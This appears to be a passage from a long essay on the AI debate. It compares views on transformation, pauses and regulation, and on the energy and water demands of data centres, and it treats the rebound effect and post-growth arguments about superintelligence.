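The question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will help or harm society. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think public debate keeps skipping the first question. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". By these definitions, Andreessen, Amodei and Bengio are all transformationalists. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the skeptics, though they do expect large effects eventually.

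Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is only likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but with different models. Strong skeptics, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust such forecasts altogether.

The closest thing to Vogt in this debate is the forecaster Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic. He argues that anything subject to competition eventually runs into natural limits, and he fits technologies to the same S-shaped curve that Odum used for populations, often comparing them to animals and their carrying capacity. This approach has failed him much as it failed Vogt. In 2005 he estimated that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, though he called the figure notional, and in the United States it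 is now about 92 per cent. Kurzweil replies that each technology does level off, but another takes over and climbs more steeply. Borlaug's admirers answer Vogt in the same way, saying that somebody raises the limit. People do make the argument from limits about AI, but they doubt that superintelligence is coming, so they have little reason to want a pause.

Fisher and Severini argue that the camps divide over three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and growth explodes, but if bottlenecks do, growth stagnates. They cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, which points towards stagnation.

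They conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. The burden is lighter for someone asking for precautions, such as Bengio, who has to show only that the chance of superintelligence is big enough to matter. Some of the skeptics' case has also weakened since January 2025. Acemoglu argued that systems trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans, but Nolan reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

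Vogt's idea of limits may still apply here. The pandemic shook the Astral Codex Ten reviewer's faith in wizardry, because scientists produced vaccines in record time but governments still mishandled masks, tests and distribution. The reviewer wondered whether people had reached a "carrying capacity" for complexity, a limit on how complex a system they can manage. The review doesn't connect this with AI, but Amodei's essay opens with a similar doubt about whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. On this reading, a pause advocate is a prophet after all, and the scarce resource is institutions' ability to keep up with AI.

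### Open models and central brakes

Mann's wizards like large central systems and his prophets like small local ones, but many people in the AI debate have the opposite preferences. Andreessen prefers markets to centralised systems, which he thinks have no need to care about individuals. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wants companies and start-ups to build aggressively, governments not to shelter a cartel of big firms, and open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, to spread without barriers.

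Investors have commercial reasons to agree. *AI is Oil, Not God*, published in the investor's newsletter Not Boring, argues that more competition between models would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from building a duopoly. The writer cheerfully calls signing a letter on the subject, which Google had signed, selfish but also good for consumers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wants a global "off switch" for AI development. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes this as centralised global coordination. Yoshua Bengio wants frontier AI licensed the way medicine, aviation and nuclear energy are. He and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in asking for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists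 calling for international AI regulator*).

Such a regulator would most naturally control computing power, because training a leading model takes a building full of specialised chips, and chips are easier to count than copies of a program. The 2023 US executive order already used computing power to trigger regulation, with one threshold set at 10²⁶ operations.

The reversal is only partial, though. A wizard wants a central power plant because it produces a lot, whereas a pause advocate wants a central authority because it can refuse permission. Open-source models can be dispersed only after they have been trained, and training a leading one still requires the kind of giant installation that Mann's wizards admire. Bengio would centralise the rules but give more people a say over them. He lists concentrated power among his three global threats, and says that decisions affecting everyone should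 not rest with a small group in a handful of countries.

In his October letter he recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. He tells the story to show the harm a race can do, but it is also evidence about how likely his own proposal is to succeed.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, combines the wizards' faith in invention with the prophets' preference for decentralised systems. In a November 2023 essay he called his position "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't need a central authority, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software.

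In a follow-up in January 2025, he added a centralised way to slow AI in an emergency. Large AI chips would keep running only with weekly approval from several international bodies, which could together cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He would turn to this only if milder measures, such as making companies liable for harm, looked inadequate. He is wary of centralised power, so his willingness to give these bodies so much of it suggests how hard it is to slow AI by decentralised means alone.

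### Going on or holding back

The best reason to keep Mann's types is that they describe a choice people face even when they agree about the technology. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he says that AI will soon be superhuman and that its builders sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By his account, his colleagues at Anthropic understood this and carried on because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called that a "hubristic gamble". He hoped companies would agree on the pace of development, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary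 ban on improving what models can do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed there. Sorting people by belief would group him with Coxon, but the two differ in the way Mann's wizards differ from his prophets.

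Even here, Mann's two types fit only loosely, because wanting everyone to slow down is different from stopping alone. Nolan writes that in July more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR to evaluate the companies from outside. Bengio is still building AI through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that aims to make AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

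Andreessen has a harsher explanation for people who build AI and warn about it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He advises readers to watch what these builders do and ignore what they say. He also compares the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists gave cover to bootleggers who profited from the ban.

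Their actions don't show whether their warnings are sincere. Leaders who would stop if everyone else did, but who think that stopping alone would let someone more reckless take the lead, would both warn and build, just as a boaster or a bootlegger would. Coxon says that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private, which counts against the boasting theory. Andreessen's suspicion of motives also applies to him, since his firm invests in technology companies that AI rules would burden.

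Amodei and Bengio differ mostly on whether a careful company makes the race safer by taking part. Bengio grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to shipping the next model. He says Amodei and OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, gave speeches to the Security Council very like his own but haven't acted on them. Fisher and Severini add that believing advanced AI is inevitable intensifies the race, because competitors who hold that belief will do almost anything to get there first.

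Coxon was more hopeful. He thought warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable, whereas one reader of Crawford's draft had expected developers to patch the fault and carry on. The record so far is mixed. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, but OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

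### A map with three groups

Oldenburg and Papyshev divide participants in the debate into people who fear extinction, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars, who care most about current harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. They took one manifesto from each group: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They used these texts to compare what future each group wants, whom it trusts with power, what it thinks science is for, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

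They found that the three disagree most over who should decide. MIRI looks to international bodies, Andreessen to entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR to the communities a technology affects, which it thinks should be free to refuse it. They found that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. They argue that this narrows policy, and prefer rules that regulators keep adjusting as they see how systems behave in use.

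The finding about determinism is weaker than the others, because "This will happen unless we act" is a conditional forecast, which anyone writing a manifesto is likely to make. Using a single text per group also leaves out many views. Amodei and Bengio both worry about extinction, but Amodei denies that it is inevitable or even probable from first principles, and Bengio insists that the race is a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor don't belong to any of the three groups.

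The third group is still worth adding because it includes the people who most resemble Mann's prophets. DAIR wants decisions made locally, puts community ahead of markets, and considers not building something a respectable outcome. MIRI shares only this willingness to hold back, and would enforce it centrally.

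## Objections to AI over energy, water and growth

The computers that train and run AI sit in data centres, which need land, electricity and usually water for cooling. The dispute over building them is about nearly the same question of physical limits that Mann started with. People who write about data centres don't seem to use his terms, so the comparison is not their own, but it fits this dispute better than the one over extinction.

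### How much electricity and water data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy statistics and forecasts for governments, has barely changed its projection of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. *Energy demand from AI*, part of a report from April 2025, projected growth of nearly 15 per cent a year, from about 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. The 2030 figure is slightly more than Japan uses in a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects a rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The agency's latest annual outlook projects roughly 1,000 in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*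 (2026).

The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres therefore used about 1.7 per cent of the total and accounted for roughly 8 per cent of that year's growth. The pressure is much greater where companies want to build. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest outlook, gives the combined demand of fewer than 100 large AI projects as 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Companies will probably not build them all, but if they did and ran them at full power for a year, the projects would use about 440 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as every data centre in the world used in 2025.

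Water is a smaller problem globally but can be a worse one locally, such as in a dry county where a data centre and residents share an aquifer. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity, and that this could reach about 1,200 billion by 2030. A wheat crop needs roughly half a metre of water over a season, so 560 billion litres would grow about 110,000 hectares of wheat, out of some 220 million planted worldwide. Mann may be right that fresh water is the resource most likely to run short, but data centres would be a small part of the reason.

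### Whether to build the power plants

In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, led by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, asked the US Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. They cited the effects on electricity bills, the climate and water.

The argument from limits depends largely on construction times. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, while power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026) reports a UN commission's warning that in many regions data centres are going up much faster than the grids they need. Gas and coal plants fill much of the gap. 金融界 reports that the IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise 70 per cent by 2030, and governments in Southeast Asia to depend on coal for longer than it had thought. Other people also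 need the electricity. In emerging economies outside China, about 85 per cent of households face high temperatures, and fewer than 20 per cent have air conditioning.

This is a good argument for building more slowly but a weak one for stopping. A grid that is too small this year can be big enough in ten years, whereas Vogt thought most of the world had already exceeded its carrying capacity. The IEA also expects data centres to produce only about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. The campaigns have not stopped the boom. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* lists $160 billion of American data-centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026.

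A wizard would answer by supplying more power. Google has signed a deal for electricity from small nuclear reactors, Amazon has also made a nuclear deal, and Microsoft plans to use power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. American developers are planning gas plants beside their data centres, though the IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of those projects have started clearing land or building.

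The wizard's other answer is efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours annually. AI could also save energy elsewhere by running factories and grids better. The agency estimates that this could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or about 3,600 terawatt-hours, which is several times what data centres use. But the saving equals 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, and it depends on companies overcoming the barriers to using AI this way. The agency also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

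Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, doubts the forecasts both sides rely on. He has argued since the 1970s for efficiency and renewable sources over large central power stations. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry said information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Many people believed it, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants.

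Lovins thinks the same thing could happen again. AI's electricity demand is the product of several unknown quantities, such as how much AI people will buy and how much power each use will need, so the uncertainties multiply. Forecasters also extrapolate from a few hotspots. In northern Virginia, developers have contracts for 40 gigawatts, about eight times what data centres there now draw, and many of the projects proposed across the country will never be built. A power plant lasts for decades, so households may have to pay for it if the customer fails or never arrives. Lovins would make developers guarantee their payments, backed by bonds or insurance, so that a market would price the risk of default. He would also pair new data centres with solar, wind and batteries.

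His dislike of big power stations is typical of Mann's prophets, but he questions whether AI needs the supply rather than whether the earth can provide it. His remedies are markets and new technology, which a wizard could accept.

The evidence since then supports Lovins more than the boom might suggest. He expected data centres to account for 5 to 10 per cent of the growth in world electricity use, and in 2025 they accounted for 8 per cent. The forecasts he attacks are far above the IEA's. One from the consultancy McKinsey had data-centre use rising 441 per cent between 2023 and 2030, which from his 2023 baseline means about 1,900 terawatt-hours, roughly twice the IEA's latest figure. The IEA also thinks the more aggressive near-term scenarios have become less likely, but because chips and equipment are in short supply, whereas Lovins was worried about too few customers. His case seems weakest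 on demand, since AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025, and the big AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue.

### Why cheaper AI can use more energy

Electricity use rose by half even though the energy per task fell at least tenfold. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, people would have had to run at least fifteen times as many. The number of users only tripled, so most of the rest of the increase must have come from heavier use and harder tasks. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. The fifteenfold estimate is rough because some of the electricity is used to train new models.

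When something becomes cheaper or more efficient to use, people tend to use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines had made coal more useful and Britain was burning more of it. Suppose the energy per task falls by a factor of k, and people respond by running k^ε times as many tasks, where ε measures how strongly they respond. Total energy use is then multiplied by

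k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)

If ε is below 1, efficiency saves energy, but less than an engineer would expect. If it is above 1, efficiency increases total use. With k at 10, a 50 per cent increase in electricity corresponds to an ε of about 1.18. But this estimate attributes all the extra use to efficiency, when some of it surely came from better models and from investors' willingness to subsidise them. The figures show that total energy use rose as efficiency improved, but not that efficiency caused the rise.

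The same arithmetic applies to money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, people who buy ten times as much AI of the same quality a year later spend 23 per cent less, while those who buy twenty times as much spend 54 per cent more. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

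Price is only a rough guide to energy use, however, because it also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. A company can therefore cut its prices without saving any energy. How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the test used to compare models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes estimates of about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another. People also rarely settle for last year's quality. Someone who switches to a model that reasons for longer may use more energy per question, even though answers of the old quality now cost almost nothing.

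### Growth as the danger

The rebound effect is central to two papers that connect ecological limits with the risk from AI. Both draw on post-growth economics, which holds that societies should stop pursuing economic growth and seek wellbeing within ecological limits.

The earlier paper is by the ecologist Salvador Pueyo and appeared four years before ChatGPT. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, supposes that programmers have already solved the technical problem of giving a superintelligence the goals they want. He then asks what would happen if it emerged in an economy where governments leave nearly everything to the market. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition favours them, whatever the people in charge would prefer. He writes the earnings that all firms retain as

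RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is the value of what firms produce, w is wages, L labour, i the payments to owners, δ depreciation, K capital and g taxes. A firm can grow faster by shrinking anything it subtracts from F. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Machines replace senior managers because the machines make better decisions. Payments to owners disappear too, because a firm that pays no dividends will outgrow one that does. Pueyo finds some hope in this, since the rich would have as much reason as anyone to prevent it.

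He applies the same reasoning to nature. Very advanced technology could recover scattered minerals and make substitutes for scarce plants and animals, so every shortage would become a shortage of energy. Warren Weaver also reduced everything to energy, but thought people would run out of room first. Pueyo thinks that even with nuclear fusion, growth would run into limits such as waste heat. He expects firms to turn each saving from efficiency into more growth, an "extreme rebound effect", so efficiency would not prevent the damage.

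By a rough calculation, the limit seems real but distant. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If that grew by 3 per cent a year and all of it came from fusion, in about 140 years the waste heat would equal 1 per cent of the sunlight the earth absorbs. That would warm the planet roughly as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere so far.

The disaster Pueyo describes comes mostly from his starting assumptions, which remove nearly every political and technical constraint on firms. His mechanism also needs competition, because nothing would force a company or an AI that got far enough ahead to maximise its earnings. But the paper describes a danger that doesn't require any machine to disobey. The reader of Crawford's draft who doubted that there had to be a plot described such a danger too.

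O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the present economy pursues growth at the expense of wellbeing and the environment, and that companies competing in it will build AI that serves growth. If the AI is powerful enough, growth could become explosive. This could be catastrophic for the environment, because economic activity is hard to separate from energy and material use, and efficiency savings lead to more consumption. O'Neill and colleagues would therefore change the economy along with the technology. Their proposals include capping resource use, aiming for enough instead of the maximum, treating AI as a commons, and preferring tools to agents that act by themselves.

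A cap on total energy use deals with rebound directly, because more efficient data centres could produce more AI but couldn't push energy use above the cap. However, AI companies can outbid almost anyone for the energy the cap allows. Pueyo himself points out that biofuels contributed to famines by competing with food. A cap would need a rule about who gets the energy, and it would have to cover countries that are racing each other.

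The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that an AI would take on the goals of the economy that built it. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing advanced AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. But a company that wants growth may train its model to write code or refuse dangerous requests, and the model learns from that training, not from the company's desire for growth. A society that had given up on growth could still build an AI with the wrong goals. It might have more time to notice, since fewer companies would be racing to build AI, and this seems a better argument for their view than the claim about training.

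They also measure AI's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and extrapolate to models 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. But a model that can handle a task 5,000 times longer is not obviously 5,000 times more capable. Their worry about speed has held up better, because METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about half the seven months they used.

### Resources and control

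"Prophet" therefore covers two groups in the AI debate, one worried about resources and the other about losing control. Both groups can want the same moratorium. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new AI data centres in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up. That reasoning is closer to Bengio's than to a complaint about water. Pueyo and O'Neill's group hold both concerns, but most arguments for one don't support the other.

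If a company ran its data centres entirely on spare solar power and used no fresh water, most of the environmental objection would disappear, but someone who fears superintelligence would be just as worried. If AI stopped improving but its electricity use tripled, environmental critics would worry more and people who fear superintelligence would worry less.

Critics of AI can also disagree about whether it is powerful at all. Lovins describes it as resting on "unproven concepts" and "disputed performance", which is partly why he opposes building power stations for it. Coxon expects it to be superhuman soon. A campaigner who thinks chatbots waste electricity and a researcher who thinks they could end humanity can sign the same petition, but each would find the other's main reason hard to believe.

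People worried about resources and people worried about control disagree most about efficiency. A chip that does the same work with a tenth of the electricity saves resources, unless people use so much more computing that the saving disappears. But it may also make AI harder to control, because it lets more people train dangerous models, in smaller buildings that a regulator would find harder to spot.
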